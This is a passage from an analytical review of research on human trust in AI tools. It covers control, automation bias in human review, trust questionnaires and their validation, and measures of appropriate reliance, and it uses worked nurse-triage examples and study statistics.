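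A more recent study found no effect on trust. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, gave 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers ten minutes to improve a diabetes prediction model by changing its training data. Half chose which variables and ranges of values to keep (manual steering). The other half chose which of the software's suggested corrections to apply (automated steering).

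Manual steering produced significantly more accurate models. In the manual group, 84% of participants improved on the original model, compared with 67% in the automated group. But trust, measured with a questionnaire before and after the task, did not change significantly in either group, and the change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .896).

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the level of control does not significantly affect trust, but their data can't support a claim that general. Both groups had some control, so the study compared more control with less, and the experiments with the maths scores suggest that the step from none to some matters most. Participants also had access to their steering tools when they filled in the first questionnaire, so the starting score would already include any trust gained from having the tools. With 37 people in each group,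 a rough calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

The participants' comments suggest another reason for the result. Some said making changes helped them understand the predictions, while others worried about damaging medical data. Control can therefore raise one person's trust and lower another's, which would leave the average unchanged. Control can also draw attention to a system's mistakes, as in the experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who corrected boxes on photographs came to trust the system less.

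Students valued both explainability and controllability in Drzyzga's survey of 12 aspects of the two, but the results are not conclusive. The students answered questions about recommender systems in general, before the planned study dashboard existed. The medians were similar, but opinions often varied widely. The lowest-rated controllability item, that a result should match the student's own assessment, isn't really about control, because a system could agree with every student's self-assessment without giving any of them a say. In addition, 26 of the 179 respondents did not rate this item.

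### Whether reviewers catch errors

Many organisations that use AI for important decisions have a person check its output, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. All three depend on people noticing when the AI is wrong.

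*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a nurse follows a wrong rating despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the tool gave no warning. Researchers first described the problem in aviation, where people cross-checked less when automation was present.

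Recent medical experiments have found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
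|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists miss errors in practice. Part of each gap may also be there because correct suggestions helped.

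*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals. Compared with a baseline, correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and explanations do not reliably prevent this.

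Training may partly protect people from automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions about breast cancer risk, a higher level of training greatly reduced this bias. But only 20 trainee doctors took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Evidence from a real clinic is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared some patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, which should have made the notes differ. But it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught, because doctors who ignored the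 chatbot completely would have produced the same result.

A reviewer can correct a system's errors but can also overrule decisions that were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50. The review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer overrules fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions.

| | No review | Reviewer overrides 2% of good decisions | Reviewer overrides 4% of good decisions |
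|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors that remain | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| New errors by the reviewer | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 39 | 58 |
| Overrides in all | 0 | 49 | 68 |

If a human reviewer corrects 30 of an AI system's bad decisions, which is most of them, but wrongly overrides 2% of its 950 good ones, the review removes 11 errors overall. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4%, the review adds eight errors. The break-even rate is 30/950, or about 3.2%. A manager who counted overrides as a sign of careful oversight would prefer the reviewer with the 4% rate, because that reviewer overrides more decisions.

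The more reliable a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, the break-even rate for wrong overrides falls to 6/990, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of good decisions would then raise the number of errors from 10 to about 24, even though the same reviewer reduced errors when the system was less reliable.

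Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the 30 corrected errors would have left heart attack patients in the waiting room, and the 38 new ones sent patients with sprained ankles to a doctor too early, the hospital should keep the reviewer. It could also ask her to check only the ratings that would leave a patient waiting, where a mistake does the most harm.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for it to succeed. In a *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, they spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In *synergy*, they correct the bad outputs and keep the good ones, ideally so well that people and AI together do better than either would alone.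 The reviewer in the example achieves synergy at 2%, if she would do worse without the system, but not at 4%.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that checking individual outputs is not enough. Someone should review combined results, often over days or weeks, and be able to retrain or redesign the system. Someone else should enforce legal and contractual duties. A nurse who sees 30 patients in a shift is unlikely to notice that the tool has become slightly worse for women since March. An analyst with 20,000 records might notice, but can't help an individual patient during her visit.

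Badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The illusion can also affect the public. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, cites research suggesting that a human in the loop is crucial to the perceived legitimacy of AI decisions in areas such as policing and the courts. But Bareis also cites an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which human oversight did not counter people's overconfidence in corrupted algorithms. A human reviewer may therefore make a system look trustworthy even without catching any errors.

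### Whether control replaces trust

The argument that control can substitute for trust has three steps:

1. To trust a system is to be willing to depend on it when it could let you down.
2. As far as you control the system, it can't let you down, because you can prevent or correct its failures.
3. Therefore trust begins where control ends, and more control leaves less need for trust.

Bareis accepts something close to this conclusion and describes loss of control as a core characteristic of trust. If users had perfect knowledge of a technology and perfect control over it, trust in it would be redundant.

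In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants agreed that a person should be in the loop for now, but many expected people to move to a supervising role later, as trust grows. One interviewee, thinking of the energy industry, wanted to take people out of the loop step by step as confidence in the system grew.

Others think that control makes trust possible. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) argues that early users will trust AI agents only if they can see clear limits and know that humans can step in. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) lists questions that someone should answer before the author's grandmother trusts a system, including whether a user can challenge, correct or stop it. On this view, the option to intervene makes it reasonable to depend on a system, even for someone who seldom intervenes.

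I think the reply is right about most real systems, because the second premise holds only for perfect control. A nurse who can override any rating but has time to check only one in ten still depends on the tool for the other nine. Her power to override doesn't remove this vulnerability, but it limits the damage. If she finds that the tool is underrating chest pain, she can stop following it for those patients, which makes trusting it less risky. The argument works better for a nurse who reassesses every patient before she looks at the rating, because she doesn't rely on the tool for anything, though she also has little use for it.

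The experiments don't settle whether control replaces trust or is a reason for it. If control replaces trust, people should use a system more when they can adjust it but not think any better of it. This is roughly what happened in the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the third, people's opinion of the system also improved, as it should if control is a reason for trust.

McFarland's *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* describes the same disagreement in research on organisations. Some researchers treat trust and control as substitutes, so that low trust requires more formal control, while others think each can strengthen the other. McFarland suggests a way to combine trust and control in military AI. The law would limit what a system may do without dictating how it stays within those limits, and designers would ensure that operators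 never have to trust the system beyond them. A hospital could do something similar by letting the triage tool order the queue but never send anyone home, so that the nurse would trust it to decide how long patients wait but not whether they see a doctor.

A nurse who relies on an AI tool's off switch has to trust that the switch works, that she will notice when to use it and that the hospital won't punish her for the delay it causes. Control therefore moves some of her trust from the tool to the people who maintain the switch and write the rules. The experiments with the maths scores also give vendors a reason to offer very little control. If an adjustment of two percentiles is enough to win people over, a vendor could add a slider that hardly changes anything and sell more of a bad tool.

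## How trust in AI is measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They either ask people about it or infer it from their behavior. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

Researchers have no standard questionnaire for measuring trust in AI. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology, as well as many single questions. Two papers that report a rise in trust may therefore have measured different things.

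### How researchers build and check a questionnaire

A questionnaire consists of *items*, usually statements that people rate on a scale such as 1 to 7. One item is rarely enough, because people interpret the same words differently. Averaging several items reduces the effect of any one misreading.

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, describe how they developed a trust scale for laypeople who use medical AI. They began with six topics from earlier research, such as perceived reliability and perceived understandability. A focus group then suggested adding whether users feel in control and whether a credible institution has certified the system. The researchers wrote five items on each topic, and seven experts rated how well each item represented its topic. After this review, the researchers kept two items per topic, for a total of 16.

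Nine laypeople then explained in their own words what each item meant. One item stated that the system "uses appropriate methods". Some took this to mean ethical methods, while others thought of methods that human professionals use or methods that get the job done. When an item mentioned their "style", most thought of their lifestyle. The word "vendors" made one person think of food. The researchers reworded several items but kept "appropriate methods" in the final version.

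Next, 300 people watched a two-minute video about a health app and rated the items, which gave the researchers data for statistical checks. One check concerns *internal consistency*, or how closely the answers to different items go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, its standardised form is:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

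Five items with an average correlation of 0.75 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Alpha rises with the number of items if the average correlation stays the same. At an average correlation of 0.5, a questionnaire with 12 items has an alpha of 0.92, while one with three items has an alpha of only 0.75.

A questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items measure different things. Suppose six items ask about a triage tool's performance and six about its vendor's honesty. If the items correlate at 0.7 within each group and not at all between the groups, alpha for all twelve items is still 0.85.

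Researchers use factor analysis to study which questionnaire items have answers that rise and fall together. A *factor* is a hidden quality that would explain why the answers to a group of items do so. In exploratory factor analysis, a program looks for these groups. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the groups in advance and test how well the correlations they expect from them match those in the data.

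*Validity* is whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. Experts can judge whether the items cover the concept. Researchers can also test whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts, and whether they correlate with a relevant outcome, such as whether nurses follow the tool. A questionnaire about how pleasant the tool's screens look could have high internal consistency without measuring trust.

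### What the main questionnaires cover

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire. Its 12 items include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published another that year, with 25 items on five topics. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, from 2019, has 19 items in six groups. It scores trust separately from beliefs about the system and its developers' intentions, and from a person's general readiness to trust machines.

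Recent questionnaires tend to be shorter or more specialised. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* shortens the 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues to three items, called S-TIAS. Answering 12 items interrupts people's work, which is a problem for researchers who want to measure trust repeatedly to see how it develops.

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in the United Kingdom about the language model they mainly use. Their paper, *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, presents PT-LLM-8, a scale that covers eight qualities, including truthfulness, robustness, privacy and transparency. It also describes TILLMI, a short scale from 2025 that separately measures how close people feel to language models and how much they rely on them.

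*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire about a single piece of health advice. A language model generated the first 60 items, an automatic procedure kept 28, and ten experts reduced these to ten. Kopka and colleagues object that most older scales measure perceived trustworthiness, not trust. Most of their own items concern the user, for example "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", but one of the ten is about the quality of the advice.

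The table shows where each questionnaire covers reliability, explainability and controllability. In every case, the questionnaire measures users' beliefs about the property, not the property itself.

| Questionnaire | Items | Reliability | Explainability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Single items, such as "The system is dependable" | None | None |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Reliability, technical competence | Understandability | None |
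| Körber | 19 | Reliability and competence | Understanding and predictability | None |
| S-TIAS | 3 | No separate score | None | None |
| Larasati and colleagues | 16 | Reliability, technical competence | Understandability | "User autonomy", in part |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 | Truthfulness, robustness | Transparency | None |
| TAIGHA | 10 | None | None | None |

None of these questionnaires has a full subscale for controllability. The closest is a pair of items on user autonomy by Larasati and colleagues (alpha = 0.83). One item is "The AI system has functionalities and features I can control", and the other is about whether the user feels in control when operating them. A diagnostic app with adjustable colours and text size could score highly on both even if nobody could correct its diagnosis. The idea behind the items was broader, as one focus group member had wanted to be able to turn the system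 off at will, but the final wording doesn't cover this.

The scale by Larasati and colleagues is the only one in the table that touches on all three dimensions. Among respondents, perceived reliability correlated at 0.77 with understandability and at 0.76 with autonomy, while understandability and autonomy correlated at 0.64. These correlations are high, but respondents could still tell the three apart to some degree. They could barely separate reliability from helpfulness, which correlated at 0.94. This isn't surprising, because they had only watched a short video, and someone who likes the look of an app may rate it highly on everything.

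Yankouskaya and colleagues found that their eight qualities formed a single factor, with an alpha of 0.90, whereas Larasati and colleagues' 16 items fitted eight factors well. The design of the questionnaires, rather than a difference in how people think, probably explains much of this discrepancy. A factor appears when several items correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, so a questionnaire with one item on transparency can't reveal a separate transparency factor, even if people have distinct opinions about it.

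Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh conducted a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires for automation and robots. They selected the most cited and best validated questionnaires and worked out which differently named factors mean the same thing. They then pooled the statistical models from experiments that had used questionnaires with several factors, and concluded that the results converge on a common model of trust. A common model makes studies easier to compare, but it will leave out control if hardly any of the questionnaires cover it, even if control matters to users.

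### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues wrote seven positive items and five negative ones. Ratings of trust and distrust were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95), so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the negative items and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in the questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system".

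The researchers then used three common measures of fit to compare a one-factor model with a model that had separate factors for trust and distrust. CFI compares a model with one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is the best score. SRMR and RMSEA measure, in different ways, how far a model is from the data, so lower scores are better.

| Measure of fit | Usual standard | One factor | Two factors |
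|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-factor model fails all three standards. The two-factor model is clearly better but still misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) were more critical of the questionnaire in an earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*. They found its quality somewhat acceptable only with two factors and after removing items, and they called for more work on it or a new scale. The 2025 version keeps all 12 items and recommends calculating two scores. The earlier version also tested an eight-item scale for AI by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which performed well.

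Separate scores for trust and distrust can reveal differences that an average hides. A nurse on her first day with a triage tool might give it 2 for trust and 2 for distrust, because she knows nothing about it. A colleague who has seen it do well with chest pain and badly with toddlers might give it 6 for both. If the hospital reverses the distrust items and averages all 12, the nurses score 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale. The first nurse needs experience with the tool, while her colleague may already have a good idea of when to follow it.

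The two factors could also result from how people respond to the wording of the items. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others misread negative ones, so positive and negative items can form separate groups even when they measure the same thing. This has happened with usability questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. For example, some theorists associate distrust with strong negative emotions such as fear, and trust with calmer ones. The emotions participants reported in the experiment partly fit this distinction.

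The reply is reasonable, but the data can't show whether it is right, because all the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively. The same is true of the scale by Kopka and colleagues, which also has two factors. Their factors correlate at −0.84 and so share about 70% of their variation, which suggests that few people feel strong trust and strong distrust about the same piece of advice. Researchers could test the simpler explanation, that the wording produces the two factors, by adding items such as "I do not feel confident in the system". If these grouped with the distrust items, that explanation would probably be correct. Until then, there is no harm in reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

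### Measuring what people do

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice when making decisions. Eight of the experiments reported the *agreement fraction*, the share of people's decisions that match the AI's advice. Eight reported the *switch fraction*, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.

How often people agree with an AI is easy to record but hard to interpret. A nurse who agrees with a triage tool on 90% of patients may be following it, or she may have reached the same conclusions by herself. How often she changes her decision to match the tool's is better evidence that it influenced her, but this measure doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

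When people make numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If a nurse expects a patient to wait 40 minutes, an AI tool predicts 60, and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the tool and 1 if she adopts its figure.

*Delegation* means leaving a task entirely to the system. Dietvorst and colleagues measured it by letting people choose between a model's forecasts and their own. Delegation is closer to the definition of trust than agreement is, because people give up the chance to judge each case and have something to lose if the system fails. But it doesn't measure trust alone, since many more people in those experiments chose the model when they could adjust it, even though their confidence in it hardly changed.

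*Monitoring* is how often people check on a system that they could leave alone. A nurse, for example, might open a patient's record before accepting an AI's rating, or accept the rating without looking. Less checking suggests more trust, but she may also check less because 12 people are waiting. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice that their navigation system had failed until the ship ran aground. To judge their trust, a researcher would need to know whether they missed the failure because they trusted the system, were busy or had stopped thinking about it.

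Delegation and monitoring are likely to become more important as AI agents take over long tasks. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed measures mostly for tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the AI's advice. A lawyer who asks an AI for a draft contract may keep half of it, rewrite a third and delete the rest, and it isn't obvious how to calculate an agreement fraction from this.

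### Appropriate reliance in 100 cases

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios to measure it, both of which use only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): among the cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
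- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): among the cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose a nurse marks 100 patients as urgent or not urgent. After each decision, she sees an AI triage tool's rating and can change her mind. Doctors later establish which patients were urgent.

| At first | Patients | What the nurse does next | Right in the end |
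|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her decision | 50 |
| Both are wrong | 8 | Keeps her decision | 0 |
| Nurse wrong, tool right | 30 | Switches for 24 | 24 |
| Nurse right, tool wrong | 12 | Holds firm for 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 77 |

Her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.80, and her RSR is 3/12, or 0.25. The tool helps her a great deal, raising the number of patients she is right about from 62 to 77, but the tool alone would have been right about 80.

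Her accuracy rises from 62% to 77%, and she ends up agreeing with the tool about 91 patients. These simpler measures do not show that she switched to the tool's incorrect answer for nine of the 12 patients whom she had judged correctly and the tool had misjudged.

The two ratios are most useful together. This nurse switches to the tool's answer 80% of the time when she should and 75% of the time when she shouldn't, so she can hardly tell good advice from bad. She switches in 33 of the 42 disagreements. If she had switched at random at that rate, she could have expected to make correct decisions for about 76 patients. Her judgement about when to follow the tool therefore adds only about one correct decision in 100.

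To be more accurate than the tool, the nurse must rightly keep her own judgment more often than she wrongly keeps it. She currently keeps it rightly for three patients and wrongly for six. If her RAIR stayed at 0.80, she would need to keep it for at least seven of the 12 patients whom the tool misjudges, an RSR of about 0.58. A nurse who always knew when to follow the tool would score 1 on both ratios and be right about 92 patients.

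A nurse who accepted every rating would have an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and would be right about 80 patients. If all errors are equally bad, she would do better than the nurse in the example, although blind acceptance is the opposite of what most people mean by appropriate reliance. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy to show how good the decisions were, as well as the two ratios to show whether the person contributed anything by choosing when to follow the advice.

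Schemmer and colleagues leave out the eight patients whom the nurse and the tool both rated wrongly. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts these cases as over-reliance because the nurse ended up with the tool's wrong answer. By that measure, she over-relied on 17 of the tool's 20 wrong ratings, or 85%. But she had made eight of these mistakes before she saw the tool's rating, so calling them reliance is misleading. However, leaving them out means that a nurse's ratios don't improve when she rechecks a case where she and the tool agree and finds that both are wrong.

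The ratios also need a lot of data. An RSR of 3 out of 12 is compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.53. More accurate AI increases the amount of data needed, because it makes fewer errors for people to catch. If the tool were wrong about only two patients in 100, and the nurse had judged 60% of those correctly, researchers would need about 1,000 patients to collect 12 such cases.

Researchers can calculate these ratios only if they record what the person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a first decision, saw the advice and then decided again. Many real tools, however, show their advice immediately, and people who have already made a decision may treat advice differently. The experiment with pharmacists suggests this, since a false alarm reduced trust most among those who had already checked the pills themselves.

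### Why questionnaire scores and behaviour diverge

Trust questionnaires seem to predict well what people say they would do. In a study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Their scores on the 12-item trust scale by Jian and colleagues were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. The scores, together with the system's performance and people's backgrounds, explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to follow the system. A second study of 270 people varied the system's integrity and had similar results.

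Kopka and colleagues compared scores on the same scale with people's behavior. They gave 385 people in the United Kingdom a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or wait. Participants then read advice from a language model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. In 146 cases, the first choice differed from the advice, so the participant could switch to the advised option. In these cases, scores on the scale by Jian and colleagues correlated with switching at 0.24, and scores on the trust items of the new scale at 0.35.

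Squared, these correlations account for about 6% and 12% of the variation in switching, compared with more than 70% for intentions. The new scale may be better, as Kopka and colleagues argue, but a rough calculation suggests that a gap this size could still be due to chance (p is about .09).

Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured intentions and behaviour. An item such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" closely resembles an item about trust, and people answer both within a few minutes, so the two answers are likely to agree. But a single choice is a crude measure of behaviour, because someone who would follow such advice seven times out of ten might refuse it on the one occasion a study records.

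A retired doctor who is confident in her own judgement may trust the AI more than a layperson does and still switch to its answer less often. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can also report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. Their trust is real, but there is no reliance to observe, because they would have made the same decisions without it.

Measuring trust after a decision can also raise its correlation with reliance. People in the study by Kopka and colleagues rated their trust after they had decided, so those who had just switched may have given higher ratings to be consistent with their choice. Researchers who want to show that trust leads to reliance should measure trust first, though asking about it may make people more careful.

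Even a questionnaire that predicted switching perfectly would not show whether people switched at the right times. The nurse in the example switched in 33 of 42 disagreements, and nine of those switches were mistakes. A high trust score would have predicted the frequent switching well, but not the number of mistakes.

### What a study of calibrated trust has to record

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so a study can't establish calibration from trust scores alone. A score of 5 out of 7 can't be judged too high or too low for a tool that is right 80% of the time, because the two numbers have no common scale. Scharowski and colleagues found that people gave the chatbot with correct answers an average trust score of 4.57 and the one with wrong answers 2.00. Trust moved in the right direction, but these scores don't show whether 4.57 was the right amount of trust in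 a chatbot that had made no mistakes.

To make a claim about calibration, researchers would need to record at least the following:

- How well the system performs on the task in question, with separate figures for groups that matter, such as adults and toddlers.
- What people expect of it in the same units, for example how many of the next 100 ratings of toddlers they think will be right. This measures perceived reliability, so the study also needs a measure of their willingness to depend on the tool.
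- For each case, the person's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the right answer.
- Trust and behaviour at several points in time, including after the system has become better or worse, and whether people had any way of noticing the change.

Participants should also have something to lose, but evidence from such studies is thin. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers rather than people with relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. In about half, the researchers acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a limitation. Most of the experiments measured reliance in isolated interactions, so they can't show whether people learn over weeks when to follow a system.

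In a real hospital, the right answer is often the hardest piece of data to obtain. If a nurse treats a sprained ankle as urgent, a doctor will notice the mistake within the hour. If she follows an AI tool's advice and sends home a man whose chest pain was a heart attack, he may go to a different hospital or die at home, and her records will show only that she and the tool agreed.

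## Whether the three are parts of trust or causes of it

A hospital that wants its nurses to trust a triage tool could make the tool more accurate, explain its ratings better or make them easier to override. Whether these steps should raise trust depends on how reliability, explainability and controllability relate to trust. Researchers have variously treated the three as parts of trust, causes of trust or grounds for trust, often without saying which.

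### Three readings

If the dimensions are *parts* of trust, a nurse who believes an AI tool is reliable already trusts it to some extent, because that belief is part of trust. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (Jiang, Li and Liu, 2025) takes this approach. Its survey of 408 interns in China treats trust in AI as made up of six qualities, including reliability, transparency and benevolence.

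If the dimensions are causes of trust, the nurse first believes that the tool is reliable, explainable and controllable, and that belief may or may not make her willing to depend on it. If they are grounds for trust, they are properties of the tool that justify trusting it, whether or not she has noticed them.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Anyone who holds the three beliefs has at least some trust | People who hold all three and are not at all willing to depend on the tool |
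| Causes | Changing a belief changes trust afterwards | Experiments in which the belief changes and trust does not |
| Grounds | Nothing about what people feel, only when trust is deserved | A case where the property gives no reason for trust |

Surveys of users can't test the claim that reliability, explainability and controllability are grounds for trust. If a tool improves and nurses don't trust it more, their trust is badly calibrated, but the improvement is still a reason to trust the tool.

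A member can believe that the insurer's symptom app is reliable, explainable and controllable and still refuse to depend on it. This is a problem for the view that the three are parts of trust. A defender of that view could reply that the member lacks a fourth part, such as a belief in the insurer's goodwill, but would then have to give up the idea that the three together make up trust.

The answer may also differ between the dimensions. Lee and See's definition of trust comes close to including an expectation that the system will work. A nurse could hardly trust a tool to rank patients while being sure that it would rank them wrongly. Understanding and control are easier to separate from trust, since airline passengers trust pilots whose decisions they cannot understand or overrule.

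If trust includes a belief in reliability, the finding that perceived reliability raises trust is partly true by definition. *Factors influencing medical students’ adoption of AI educational agents*, a December 2025 survey, shows how confusing this can become. It defines trust as a belief in the AI's reliability, accuracy and security, and then treats trust as a cause of how well students expect the AI to serve them. Most models assume the opposite order, with expected performance as a cause of trust.

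### Models that estimate several dimensions together

Most studies that compare the dimensions use *structural equation models*. The researcher treats each belief as a hidden quantity, estimates it from several questionnaire items, and draws an arrow from each quantity to any others she thinks it influences. A program estimates the strength of each arrow. A standardised coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first quantity are on average half a standard deviation higher on the second, if they are equal on the other quantities with arrows to the second. Coefficients along an indirect route multiply, so two arrows of 0.5 in a row give 0.25. The researcher chooses the direction of the arrows, and a model with some of them reversed may fit the data just as well.

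Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who develop software with AI but are not professional developers. Their model has three beliefs that act on trust only through perceived reliability:

- *Perceived explainability* had a coefficient of 0.601 on perceived reliability.
- *Intention alignment*, or how well the agent keeps to what the user wants, had a coefficient of 0.476.
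- *Sense of agency*, or feeling able to interrupt the agent, edit its output and steer it, had a coefficient of only 0.091.

Perceived reliability in turn had a coefficient of 0.716 on trust. The indirect effects on trust were therefore 0.431 for explainability, 0.341 for intention alignment and 0.066 for agency. The indirect effect of agency was not statistically significant (p = .052).

Control may still matter to trust despite the small figure for agency. Sense of agency had almost no correlation with perceived reliability (0.006), but its correlation with trust was 0.232. The model allows agency to affect trust only through perceived reliability, so it can hardly detect a link that works in another way. By a rough calculation, the model implies a correlation of about 0.03 between agency and trust, far below the observed one. Gong and Gong suggest that control may give people confidence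 in themselves rather than in the AI. A user who can undo mistakes could reasonably depend on an agent more without thinking it more accurate.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their own choice. Perceived accuracy had a coefficient of 0.492 on trust (95% confidence interval 0.415 to 0.564), compared with 0.388 (0.309 to 0.469) for the feeling of understanding the system. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two coefficients is less certain than the size of each. Explainability had an indirect effect on self-reported reliance through understanding, trust and people's own opinion of how well calibrated their trust was, but over these four steps the effect was only 0.051. Explainability was much more closely linked to understanding among people who knew a lot about AI (0.541)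 than among those who knew little (0.156).

*Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems* (Mejri and Skhiri, 2026) reports a survey of 238 professionals in Europe and Southeast Asia who work with AI in procurement. The coefficients on trust were 0.64 for explainability, 0.52 for human-in-the-loop design and 0.34 for visible ethical governance. Human-in-the-loop design covers oversight and the power to override, but also social cues in the interaction, so the 0.52 doesn't measure control alone. The coefficient for explainability was higher in Europe (0.71) than in Southeast Asia (0.58), while the coefficient for human-in-the-loop design was higher in Southeast Asia (0.61) than in Europe (0.47).

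There are reasons to doubt these figures. The coefficients of 0.64 and 0.52 are identical to the simple correlations with trust in the same paper. When predictors overlap, as these do, their joint coefficients are usually smaller than their correlations. A rough calculation from the published correlations gives about 0.45 for explainability and 0.23 for human-in-the-loop design, though it omits how much people use AI, which the model includes. The coefficient for AI use is unstable, changing from −0.41 to 0.02 in a version of the model with more paths.

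Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), in *Propensity Matters*, tested Lee and See's performance, process and purpose on 105 ChatGPT users, all but one of them students. The coefficients on trust were 0.377 for performance and 0.206 for purpose, which here meant the developers' good intentions. Process, measured by how well people understood and could predict ChatGPT, had no significant effect. *Propensity to trust*, a person's general readiness to trust such systems, had a coefficient of 0.258. The first version of the model fitted the data badly, so the researchers added three links between variables, and the final version needed testing on new data.

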